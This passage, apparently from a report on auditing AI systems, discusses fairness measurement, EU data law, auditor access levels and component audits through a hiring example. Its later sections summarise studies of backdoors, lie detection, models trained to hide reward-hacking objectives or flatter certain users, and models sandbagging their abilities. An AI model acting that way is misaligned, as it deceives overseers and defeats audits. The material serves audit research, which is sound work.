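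### How wrong labels change the gap

Suppose that groups A and B are equally large, that their true selection rates are a and b, and that a share e of each group gets the wrong label at random. The people labelled A are then a mixture of both groups, and so are those labelled B:

Measured rate for A = (1 − e)a + eb

Measured rate for B = (1 − e)b + ea

Measured gap = (1 − 2e)(a − b)

With e = 0.15, the measured gap is 70% of the true one. If the system passes 40% of group A and 30% of group B, the measured rates are 38.5% and 31.5%, so the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.82, so a system that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

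The error distorts the measured gap more when one group is small. With 900 applicants from A and 100 from B, the same error rate puts 135 people from A and only 85 from B in the group labeled B, and the measured gap falls below 0.04.

If the groups are equal in size and the auditor knows e, perhaps from a sample of people who stated their own group, dividing 0.07 by 0.7 recovers the true gap. But this works only if the errors are random. Xin and colleagues tested inferred labels on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their postcode, age and sex. The gap in premiums between Black and White voters was 2.655 by self-reported race. Mixing up the labels would alone have reduced it to 1.712, much as the formula predicts, but the gap by inferred race was 3.421, 29% too large.

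Both the labelling errors and the premiums varied with where people lived. For example, the method tends to label Black voters as White if they live in mostly White areas. Location may have had an unusually strong influence in this study because the premiums varied only by postcode, age and sex. Even so, an auditor using inferred labels cannot assume that the true gap is at least as large as the measured one.

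Reported accuracy can also mislead. Xin and colleagues give a figure of 73.9% for Black voters, but this is the share of people labelled Black who had reported being Black. By their own counts, the method correctly labelled only about 65% of Black voters and labelled 140,072 of them as White.

An auditor may do better by using the probabilities directly instead of turning them into labels. Xin and colleagues tried this in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) on an income dataset that includes race, which the estimator did not use. In the comparison best supported by the data, the estimated disparity was 0.034 (standard error 0.017), against 0.028 from the recorded race. This is encouraging but imprecise, and the method relies on probabilities that are accurate on average. They also cite Kallus and colleagues (2022), who showed that auditors who infer groups can generally calculate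 only a range for the disparity. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting a single number.

### What EU law allows

EU law restricts the processing of special categories of personal data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these include ethnic origin, religious beliefs and health, but the list does not mention sex or age. An ethnicity inferred from a surname would probably count as sensitive too, so auditors are unlikely to avoid the restrictions by inferring the data instead of collecting it.

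The AI Act's exception for detecting and correcting bias at first covered only providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that provision with Article 4a, which extends the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. EU data protection bodies had asked in January for the exception to remain narrow, according to the National Law Review, and the final text still requires the processing to be "strictly necessary".

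An organisation that relies on the exception must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- It does not let other parties obtain or see the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
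- It records why it needed them.

Article 4a permits the employer to use such data, but the employer still has to ask applicants for their groups or infer them. The ban on access by other parties complicates third-party audits because the article does not mention auditors. A court might accept a contracted auditor as part of the employer's own processing, but that would be hard to reconcile with the auditor's independence. A more cautious arrangement is for the auditor to write the analysis code and the employer to run it, so that the auditor receives only totals. The auditor can first test the code on invented records with a known answer, but cannot check the real group labels this way.

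An auditor who arrives after the employer has corrected a bias may also find that the group data has been deleted. The employer should therefore keep the totals that led to the correction, as long as they do not identify anyone.

### Data that remain out of reach

Outsiders without the auditee's cooperation have even less data. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024) criticises the AI Act for giving researchers and civil society no access to data. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives vetted researchers some access to data from large online platforms.

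EU rules on privacy and secrecy may soon change again. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on a negotiating position that would allow more AI training on personal data and protect trade secrets (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

An auditee may be unable to provide the data used to build components it bought. The employer in the hiring example does not hold the training data for the agent's language model, and the supplier may refuse to disclose them as a trade secret. An auditor could prompt the model to check for memorised text, as OpenAI did, and test how it treats candidates from each group. But a supplier's datasheet is not enough to decide a criterion about the training data themselves, such as whether the people in them consented, and the auditor should report that the evidence does not allow a conclusion.

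## Auditing the model and how much access that takes

Training data shows an auditor what a model could have learned, but the auditor has to test the model to find out what it did learn. The hiring model might have picked up only part of the prejudice in the recruiters' old decisions, or exaggerated it. The choice of tests depends on how much of the model the employer lets the auditor see.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Example from the hiring system |
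|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Run test cases; change one detail at a time; search by trial and error for inputs that cause failures | Submit an application with and without a career break five years ago and compare the decisions |
| Grey-box | See how close each decision was; use the scores to guide the search for failures | Find that the career break lowers the score from 0.63 to 0.58 |
| White-box | Calculate which inputs a decision depends on; look for concepts inside the model; retrain a copy to bring out dormant abilities | Check whether the hidden layers carry information about group membership |
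| Outside-the-box | Read the code, training methods and internal test results | Learn that the employer's own tests found a gap, and how it tried to fix it |

White-box tests often use gradients, which measure how much a model's output would change if one of its inputs or internal values changed slightly. Outside-the-box access can be combined with any of the other levels, so an auditor might have all of the employer's test reports but only a web form for trying the model.

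### How many test cases a fairness gap takes

An auditor needs only black-box access to compare selection rates, but chance can distort the comparison. Suppose the hiring model passes 60% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B in the long run. If the auditor tests n random applicants from each group, the measured gap will be within this margin of the true gap about 95% of the time:

Margin = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n + 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

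With 100 applicants per group, the margin is 0.14. An auditor who measured a gap of 0.10 would have to report 0.10 ± 0.14, a range that includes no gap and a gap of 24 percentage points. With 1,000 per group, the result would be 0.10 ± 0.04, and chance could no longer plausibly explain the whole gap. Halving the margin requires four times as many test cases, so a margin of 0.02 would require about 4,700 applicants per group.

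A small test favours the auditee because it can easily miss a real gap. With 100 applicants per group and a true gap of 10 percentage points, the auditor would fail to find a statistically significant difference about 70% of the time. A finding of no significant gap is weak evidence of fairness unless the auditor also states how large a gap the test could have detected.

The auditor can use fewer test cases by submitting each application twice and changing only the details that signal the applicant's group. Suppose that of 100 such pairs, the model passes only the group A version in 12 and only the group B version in 2. The gap is again 0.10, but the margin is now 0.07 because both versions have the same qualifications. This test is narrower because it measures only how the model reacts to those details, while real applicants from the two groups may also differ in their schools and work histories.

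Seeing probabilities can also reduce the number of test cases an auditor needs. If the hiring system's agent offers a certain candidate an early interview in 30% of attempts, an auditor who repeats the request 100 times can estimate this rate only to within about 9 percentage points. With access to the probabilities behind a short answer, the auditor could calculate the rate directly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) mention this advantage in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They also warn that evaluators who have to test the public version of a product may face request limits that prevent statistically significant results.

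### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs, partly because a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they often guess wrong about failures that ordinary test sets don't cover. One such failure is a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including it.

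Black-box results can also be misleading. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't solve the problem, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached the decisions.

With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, which is usually much faster than trial and error. They can also train a copy of the model on a few examples to see whether it regains a harmful ability that its developer tried to remove.

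Casper and colleagues also hope that white-box methods will provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is hard to get from outputs. Their example is a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can collect any number of neutral replies without ruling this out. But if a classifier cannot predict from the model's internal activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably has no basis for treating them differently. An auditor could run the same test on the hiring model, but its activations would probably reveal the applicant's group because of proxies such as postcodes, so the auditor still would not know whether the model treats the groups differently.

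Casper and colleagues make a good case for what white-box tools can do, but they base it on a survey of techniques. They did not give auditors different levels of access to the same system and compare the results, and they acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on the merits of black-box access. It provides concrete evidence about the system under audit, lets the auditor try new cases, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They also say that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This claim seems too strong, since a developer could answer an auditor's queries differently from those of ordinary users.

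The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and ask when auditors need more, while Casper and colleagues say that rigorous audits generally require more. Neither paper establishes how much a given increase in access would improve a given audit.

### Why companies refuse more

Companies mainly object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and personal data, or help someone copy the model. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on the draft AI Act, Google argued instead that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input and output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

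The worry about copying has a technical basis. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders with ordinary query access worked out characteristics of a model, extracted training data or trained a new model to imitate it. Charnock and colleagues add that probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that someone with activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct some of its weights. An evaluator given a version without safeguards could misuse it, for instance to help with a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally pass on what they learned at one to another. The company also needs staff to supervise the evaluators' access.

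These risks are real, but most depend on how a company provides the access. Both groups of researchers think technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce the risks. Casper and colleagues also argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

The strength of the objections also depends on the component. The employer's scoring model would probably be of little use to a competitor, so the main concern there is the applicants' personal data. The supplier of the agent's language model could lose a lot if the model were copied. An auditor facing the supplier's objections should be able to explain what the extra access would add.

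### Trading access for data and computing power

To answer that question, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor. A probe receives whatever the auditor can see of a model, such as a query and the response, and estimates what the auditor wants to know.

The researchers varied three resources: access, data and compute. Access ranged from the output alone, to the raw score or word probabilities, to the hidden layers, starting with the one closest to the output. Data was the number of queries, and compute was the number of parameters in the probe. For each combination, they trained a probe 64 times with different random seeds and measured how well it did the audit.

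Level curves drawn from the results connect combinations of access and queries that give the same audit quality. If a curve connects "full access and 50 queries" with "outputs only and 100 queries", the auditor can make up for missing access with more queries. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the audit.

The team's first task was to estimate a fairness gap. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries to each. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was fairly large. More compute reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, and an auditor with black-box access can already see those outputs.

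The result for compute may be partly due to the method. Some of the smallest probes had so many inputs and so few parameters that each of their layers had only one or two neurons, so a larger probe was bound to do better. An auditor who subtracts one selection rate from another needs hardly any compute.

### Detecting false responses and lies

For the other two tasks, Goyal and colleagues report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false response than to a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose a detector gives three false responses scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones scores of 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a false response with an honest one, and the false response scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses at random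 gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. In the hiring example, the auditor submits a strong application from group B that the model would reject, and the employer returns the "pass" the model gave another application. The researchers chose substitutes with the opposite result but a similar level of confidence and similar contents.

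When the probe was given only the predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had, because a "pass" looks the same whichever application it belongs to. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing and the layer closest to the input added 0.05. These gains brought the average AUROC to only about 0.69, but that average includes probes trained on a single query per model. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

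How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In another version of the experiment, the researchers substituted the most similar input with the opposite result, without matching confidence. These substitutes scored close to the threshold, so a probe that could see the raw score detected them almost perfectly. An auditor who has the model's weights could run the model on the original query and compare the answers, without needing a probe.

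The third task was lie detection in four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. An answer counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the instruction.

Access to one hidden layer, the one closest to the output, raised the probes' AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More training data did not fully make up for lacking that access. Probes without access to a hidden layer reached 0.90 after training on 3,000 labelled conversations, while probes with access to one layer reached 0.92 after 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000. Making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

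The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Probes that saw only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. An access rule based on Gemma alone would underestimate the access that auditors of Mistral's model need.

These probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies that were not in their training data, such as a model denying that it knows something. With full access and the most data, the AUROC averaged 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new kinds. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it would normally give, it was close to 0.5 on two of the models. More training data often made things slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which leaves traces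 in the hidden layers but is absent when a model lies for other reasons. Auditors cannot expect to know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to what they can achieve today.

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the honest replies. It will flag 585 replies, of which 495, or 85%, are honest.

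### How far the figures carry over

The classifiers in the first two tasks had just five inputs and three hidden layers, and were trained on artificial data. A real hiring model may be far larger and have less regular faults. The study is therefore better evidence of which resource matters most for a task than of how much of that resource an auditor needs.

The researchers also trained the probes on over a thousand similar models for which they knew the right answer, an advantage that auditors lack. Their level curves show whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data, so the results look better than those of a typical run. However, someone may find a method that does more with the same resources, so Goyal and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound.

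### Searching for hidden objectives

Auditors in these three tasks knew what they were looking for. In an auditing game, a team has to find out what is wrong with a model without being told. For a well-known game in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective.

According to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*, four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. Goyal and colleagues report that access to the model's weights and training data led to a successful audit, while the team that could only send queries failed. This supports Casper and colleagues, but only one team had to work without the extra access. The game also doesn't separate the effect of access to the weights from that of access to the training data. A team might find the objective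 by reading the training data, which doesn't require white-box access.

Sheshadri and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, ran a much larger follow-up test. They trained 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the investigation succeeded if any of them was right.

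| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model writes in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose first words a second language model writes | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a white-box tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

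The three best tools were all black-box, and in each a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. One of the models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and ordinary chat seldom revealed this. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work there. The agent followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

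White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models trained more thoroughly in concealment. Often the agent had useful evidence but misread it or followed a false lead. For example, models that the tool had pushed towards honesty often reported faults they did not have.

This seriously challenges the idea that more access leads to better audits, but it has limits. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence. A human auditor who made nine false accusations for every correct one would also not be credible. The best "black-box" tools may also need more access than the public has, because they involve writing the start of the model's reply or having it continue plain text. The public version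 of a chatbot may not allow this, so auditors would still have to negotiate for it.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested a situation closer to the hiring example. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten details, for example whether to buy a car given its colour and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of these details. Some models explained their rule correctly, some had no training in explaining it, and some confidently described a different rule. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest.

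Asking the models for explanations worked at least as well as any white-box tool when the explanations were correct. When the explanations were missing or false, gradient-based tools raised prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and other popular white-box tools gave no reliable benefit. However, this auditor could not choose its ten cases. A real auditor with black-box access to the hiring model could change one detail at a time and might well discover the rule that way.

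The way researchers build such test models also affects the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models from *Pando* and found that training them to follow the hidden rule had damaged their general abilities. After the models were retrained with a gentler method, one of the white-box tools that had seemed useless tended to work better the more a model's general abilities had recovered. Wang and colleagues then planted biases about patients' sex, age and race in medical models, and again found that auditors' success depended partly on how well a model had kept its normal abilities.

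All of these researchers planted the faults themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with ones that arise on their own.

Deliberate concealment makes auditing even harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game organised by the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities and which were harmless, even with access to the models' activations. Training a model on a single correct answer brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved harmless models as well. Permission to retrain a copy was therefore more useful for measuring what a model could do than for proving that it had hidden something.

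### Which question justifies which access

Charnock and colleagues base the level of access mainly on how much a model could change the risks. They suggest black-box access for minor updates or low-risk models, grey-box access for significant jumps in ability, and white-box access for the largest jumps or when the decision to release a model depends on the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise recommends access in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence it should provide.

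Higher risk is a good reason to demand more confidence from an audit, but the experiments suggest choosing the type of access based on the question the audit needs to answer. If the hiring model had a large effect on people's lives, the employer should allow more test cases for measuring the fairness gap, and access to the hidden layers would add little.

| Audit question | Access it justifies |
|---|---|
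| Do the two groups pass at similar rates? | Black-box access with enough test cases, usually 1,000 or more per group |
| Does a particular detail affect the decision? | Black-box access if the auditor can choose the inputs; scores as well, to detect effects too small to change a decision |
| Did the employer return the model's real answers? | The weights, so that the auditor can rerun the queries; otherwise scores and hidden layers |
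| Does a language model lie? | At least one hidden layer, with labelled examples of several kinds of lies |
| Does a language model have a hidden objective? | Black-box access that includes plain-text continuation; training data and weights if the possible harm is serious |

The evidence is strongest for selection rates, where basic statistics and the experiment support the same conclusion. It is weakest for hidden objectives, because the human teams did better with more access and the AI investigator often did not. Auditors could still reasonably ask for the training data and weights of a model that could do serious harm, since skilled people have used them to find a hidden objective and the tools are likely to improve. That request would be hard to justify for the employer's scoring model unless the black-box tests had turned up something auditors could not explain from those tests.

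Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. Readers need this information most when an auditor reports finding nothing. If the auditor could only chat with the hiring system's agent, "no hidden objective found" would be very weak evidence that the agent has none.

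## Auditing decision rules, safety filters and bought-in parts

In the hiring example, an applicant with a score of 0.58 fails to reach a recruiter only because the employer set the threshold at 0.6. Thresholds, eligibility rules, filters and system prompts (standing instructions to a language model) help turn a model's output into a decision or restrict what the model can do. An auditor can read most of their settings directly, which is rarely true of a trained model. But the employer can change them in minutes, so the auditor needs every version that ran during the audit period, with dates.

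| Part | Settings to obtain | Reasons to ask for | Counts for each group | Test in a copy of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | The rule as the software applies it, including how it treats missing dates | Evidence that two unbroken years of work matter for the job | Applicants rejected | Switch the rule off and let the model score everyone |
| Threshold | Each value, and the jobs it applied to | Why 0.6 and not 0.5 | Applicants just above and just below it | Apply other values to the stored scores |
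| System prompt | The full text, including details the software inserts about each candidate | The purpose of each instruction | Messages that each instruction affected | Remove one instruction at a time |
| Text filter | Version, blocked categories and cut-off | The harm it should prevent | Passages withheld, rightly and wrongly | Run the same text with the filter off |

The employer's software may not match its written policy. For example, the policy might allow a month between jobs, while the software treats any gap as a break. The auditor can find this by reading the code and submitting a few applications close to either limit, say with gaps of 0, 1, 30 and 31 days. A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same input, so this takes far fewer test cases than auditing a model.

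### When every part passes and the system fails

Suppose the employer relaxes the eligibility rule so that parental leave counts as work. The rule now passes 80% of group A and 70% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.875. The model then passes 60% of the remaining applicants from A and 50% of those from B, a ratio of 0.833. Each part meets the four-fifths rule, but the system as a whole fails it, because it passes 48% of group A and 35% of group B, a ratio of 0.729.

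The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage (0.875 × 0.833 = 0.729). To be sure that a two-stage system meets the four-fifths rule, an employer would need a ratio of at least 0.894 (the square root of 0.8) at each stage, or 0.928 with three stages. An auditor should therefore apply the rule to the whole system and use the separate ratios to look for the cause of any failure.

To find out how much a part contributes, the auditor can switch it off in a test copy of the system and rerun the same applications. The employer's log cannot replace this test, because it holds no scores for the 200 applicants from group A and 300 from group B whom the rule rejected before the model scored them. Suppose the model passes half of them in the test copy.

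| Parts switched on | Passed from A (of 1,000) | Passed from B (of 1,000) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and model | 480 | 350 | 0.729 |
| Rule only | 800 | 700 | 0.875 |
| Model only | 580 | 500 | 0.862 |

The system would meet the criterion without either part, so the employer could fix it by changing the rule or the model.

An auditor who switches off one part at a time can miss a fault that two parts share. If the model learned from old decisions to give low scores to people with career breaks, it would reject most of the people whom the career-break rule rejects. Switching off the rule would then change little, and the auditor might conclude that the rule does no harm. To see the rule's effect, the auditor would have to switch it off and hide career breaks from the model in the same run. With four parts, there are 16 on-off combinations to test, which is manageable if the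 runs are automated.

Such tests are easier if the developers planned for them. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) recommends building in a switch that turns an AI component on or off, and keeping a registry that tracks how the versions of different components change together. The switch was intended mainly for operators who need to stop or override a component, but an auditor could use it too. The test copy must not send messages to real candidates, and it cannot reproduce how a recruiter would have reacted to a different screen.

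Testing another threshold doesn't require a new run, because the auditor can apply it to the stored scores:

| Threshold | Passed from A | Passed from B | Impact ratio | Applications for recruiters to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 408 | 273 | 0.67 | 681 |
| 0.60 | 480 | 350 | 0.73 | 830 |
| 0.55 | 560 | 441 | 0.79 | 1,001 |
| 0.50 | 608 | 518 | 0.85 | 1,126 |

If the employer set the cutoff at 0.6 to limit the recruiters' workload, the auditor can report that lowering it to 0.5 would meet the four-fifths rule but require recruiters to read 296 more applications. If the employer says that people who score below 0.6 do badly in the job, the auditor should ask for evidence, since the employer has probably hired few of them.

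### Why fair parts can make an unfair system

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that the problem extends beyond the four-fifths rule. They mainly use individual fairness, which requires a system to give similar people similar chances. For any two people, the largest acceptable difference between their chances is a number D, which depends on how much they differ in ways that matter for the task.

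Suppose two applicants' chances of passing may differ by at most D, which is 0.1 for this pair. Two parts of a system each pass the first applicant with a probability of 0.9 and the second with a probability of 0.8, so each part is fair by this definition. But applicants have to pass both parts. If the parts' decisions are independent, the applicants' chances of passing both are 0.81 and 0.64, a difference of 0.17, which is more than D.

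When both parts use the full difference D and favour the same person, the overall difference is:

D × (the favoured person's chance at one part + the other person's chance at the other part)

The overall difference exceeds D whenever the two chances add up to more than 1. With chances of 0.3 and 0.2 at each part, the difference would shrink from 0.1 to 0.05, but the ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.44.

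The theorem establishes that fair parts can combine into an unfair system, but it doesn't establish how often this happens, so an auditor still has to measure the system. Dwork and Ilvento also show that parts that look unfair can combine into a fair system. They conclude that tests of separate parts cannot safely be used to judge whether the whole system is fair.

A fair overall result can hide unfairness to a smaller group. Dwork and Ilvento describe a company that finds its job ads reach too few women. It bids more for women's attention and reaches equal numbers of women and men, but mothers still don't see the ads because sellers of household goods outbid the company. Similarly, the hiring model could make up for the eligibility rule by passing more people from group B who have no career breaks. The two groups' selection rates would match while the rule kept rejecting carers. An auditor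 should also compare results for the people a particular rule affects, here applicants with career breaks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion reached by judging a whole system from one part or a simplified version of it. An auditor can make this mistake even if every test result is correct. For example, the employer might use a threshold of 0.6 for office jobs and 0.8 for warehouse jobs, but submit only the office version for audit. An auditor could also test a filter setting that the employer later relaxes.

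To avoid such errors, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends examining the whole company. That would be excessive for an employer with one hiring system. Listing all the versions in use and testing each one end to end would prevent most of these errors.

### Filters that make more mistakes with some groups

Developers add filters to prevent harm, but a filter can also treat people unfairly. For example, if a filter removed a passage from what a recruiter sees, the applicant would be unlikely to notice, because applicants don't see the recruiter's screen.

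Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested safety filters for image generators on five dialects of English. They had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful requests from standard American English into each dialect. One open-source filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. It also caught more of the harmful requests in those two dialects, so it apparently treated the dialect itself as a sign of harm.

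Among the other filters, OpenAI's moderation service caught 30.0% of harmful requests in standard English but only 25.4% in Jamaican English. A filter called LatentGuard caught more harmful requests in African American English than in standard English. The researchers count this as over-flagging, although catching a harmful request is not a mistake. The more worrying result is that LatentGuard also flagged 8.1% of harmless requests in African American English, compared with 3.8% in standard English.

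To check whether the filters were reacting to any unusual text, the researchers added random typos to the standard requests until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The typos did not produce the same errors. The researchers then removed the bias in NSFW-T by retraining it on equal amounts of all six varieties of English, without increasing the total amount of data. This suggests that the original training data contained too little dialect, and that an auditor could recommend rebalancing the training data as a remedy.

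The main weakness of the study is that a language model wrote the dialect versions. Translating them back into standard English confirmed that the meaning had survived, but not that real speakers write this way. Job applications tend to be more formal than requests for images, so the effect in hiring may be smaller. NSFW-T even flagged fewer harmless requests in Jamaican English than in standard English, so an auditor cannot predict from one dialect how a filter will treat another.

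Filters may also flag text because of the people it mentions. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guardrails, models that check a language model's inputs or outputs. The guardrails flagged sentences from the web that mentioned transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as those that mentioned cisgender people. These sentences had already triggered at least one older filter, so the rates don't describe ordinary text. The difference may also partly reflect the kinds of websites where such mentions appear.

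Two students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. This figure probably exaggerates the guardrails' errors, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the guardrails disagreed. The guardrails also differed a lot from each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 between the two that agreed most and 0.30 between the two that agreed least. The filter an employer buys may therefore affect what a recruiter gets to read.

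To audit the hiring system's filter, the auditor needs to estimate how many harmless passages it withheld, as well as count all the withheld passages. Suppose the filter withholds 300 of 10,000 passages from group A and 900 of 10,000 from group B. People familiar with how both groups write then judge a random sample of 100 withheld passages from each group, and find that 40 from A and 70 from B are harmless. The filter has therefore withheld about 120 harmless passages from group A and 630 from group B, which is more than a fivefold difference, compared with a threefold difference in all withheld passages. The auditor also needs a sample of the passages that the filter let through, to see what it missed.

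An employer whose applicants write in several languages needs this test for each language. *AfriGuard* (2026) provides some evidence that better filters need not be expensive. It trained small filters, with 270 million parameters, on English and African languages, and they performed competitively with much larger models, including one from Google with 9 billion parameters.

### Instructions to a language model

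The hiring system's agent follows a system prompt that the employer wrote. Suppose the employer's software adds each candidate's profile to this prompt so that the agent can adjust its tone, and some profiles include "returning from parental leave". The auditor would want to know whether the agent also offers those candidates different interview times.

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) found in *Position is Power* that the placement of demographic information in a prompt can affect a model's output. They told six commercial language models which of 50 demographic groups a user belonged to, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The models then described various groups and ranked people to receive resources. All six produced more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt, and their rankings could also differ more from those they gave without the information.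 The models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed, but the experiment is easy to repeat with a current model.

The model's developer can add instructions that take precedence over the employer's prompt, and a company between them can add more. Neumann and colleagues point out that there may be no single party well placed to know all the instructions. They could not see the developers' own prompts, so they tested only the instructions that a customer can change. Asking the model to reveal its instructions is unreliable because some providers tell it to refuse.

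To test the prompt, an auditor can remove one instruction or inserted detail at a time and compare the messages the agent writes to the same test candidates. The auditor would learn little by deleting the whole prompt, since the agent would no longer do the same job. The auditor should repeat the test if the employer changes models. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on governing AI through such instructions, reports that studies repeatedly find barriers to transferring an instruction's effects.

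### What a buyer can pass on

The employer can give an auditor anything it wrote or recorded, such as its instructions to the agent and the agent's messages. It can also provide the contract, the supplier's documents and a test account if the contract allows it. It cannot pass on what the supplier never shared, which often includes the model's weights, the training data and the supplier's prompts and filters.

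The supplier may have bought parts too. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) compares AI supply chains to a blended soup, in which the ingredients are hard to separate and each party sees only some of them. An auditor may therefore be unable to switch off a supplier's filter without also switching off the model. The auditor could instead replace the whole bought-in part with something simple. In the hiring system, the auditor could compare the interview times the agent offers with those a first-come, first-served program would offer the same candidates.

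An inventory of components helps an auditor find out what there is to examine. Software companies already use a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components with their versions and suppliers. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for such a list, in seven clusters covering the inventory itself, the system, its models, its datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

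Several of these elements would be useful in an audit of the hiring system. The data flow between components shows where an application could go wrong, and the hash of a model file lets the auditor check that the employer is using the model the supplier tested. But the guidance is voluntary and written for cybersecurity. It mentions filters only as examples of security controls, and it has no element for system prompts, decision thresholds or error rates by group. An employer could follow it in full and still leave out most of the settings in this section's first table.

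Existing inventories also have large gaps. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to create inventories for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, but every inventory got 20 points for required fields that mostly identify the inventory file itself. Only 39% named any dataset, and just 211 had a meaningful description of the model. The tool used only public information, so a commercial supplier may be able to provide more on request.

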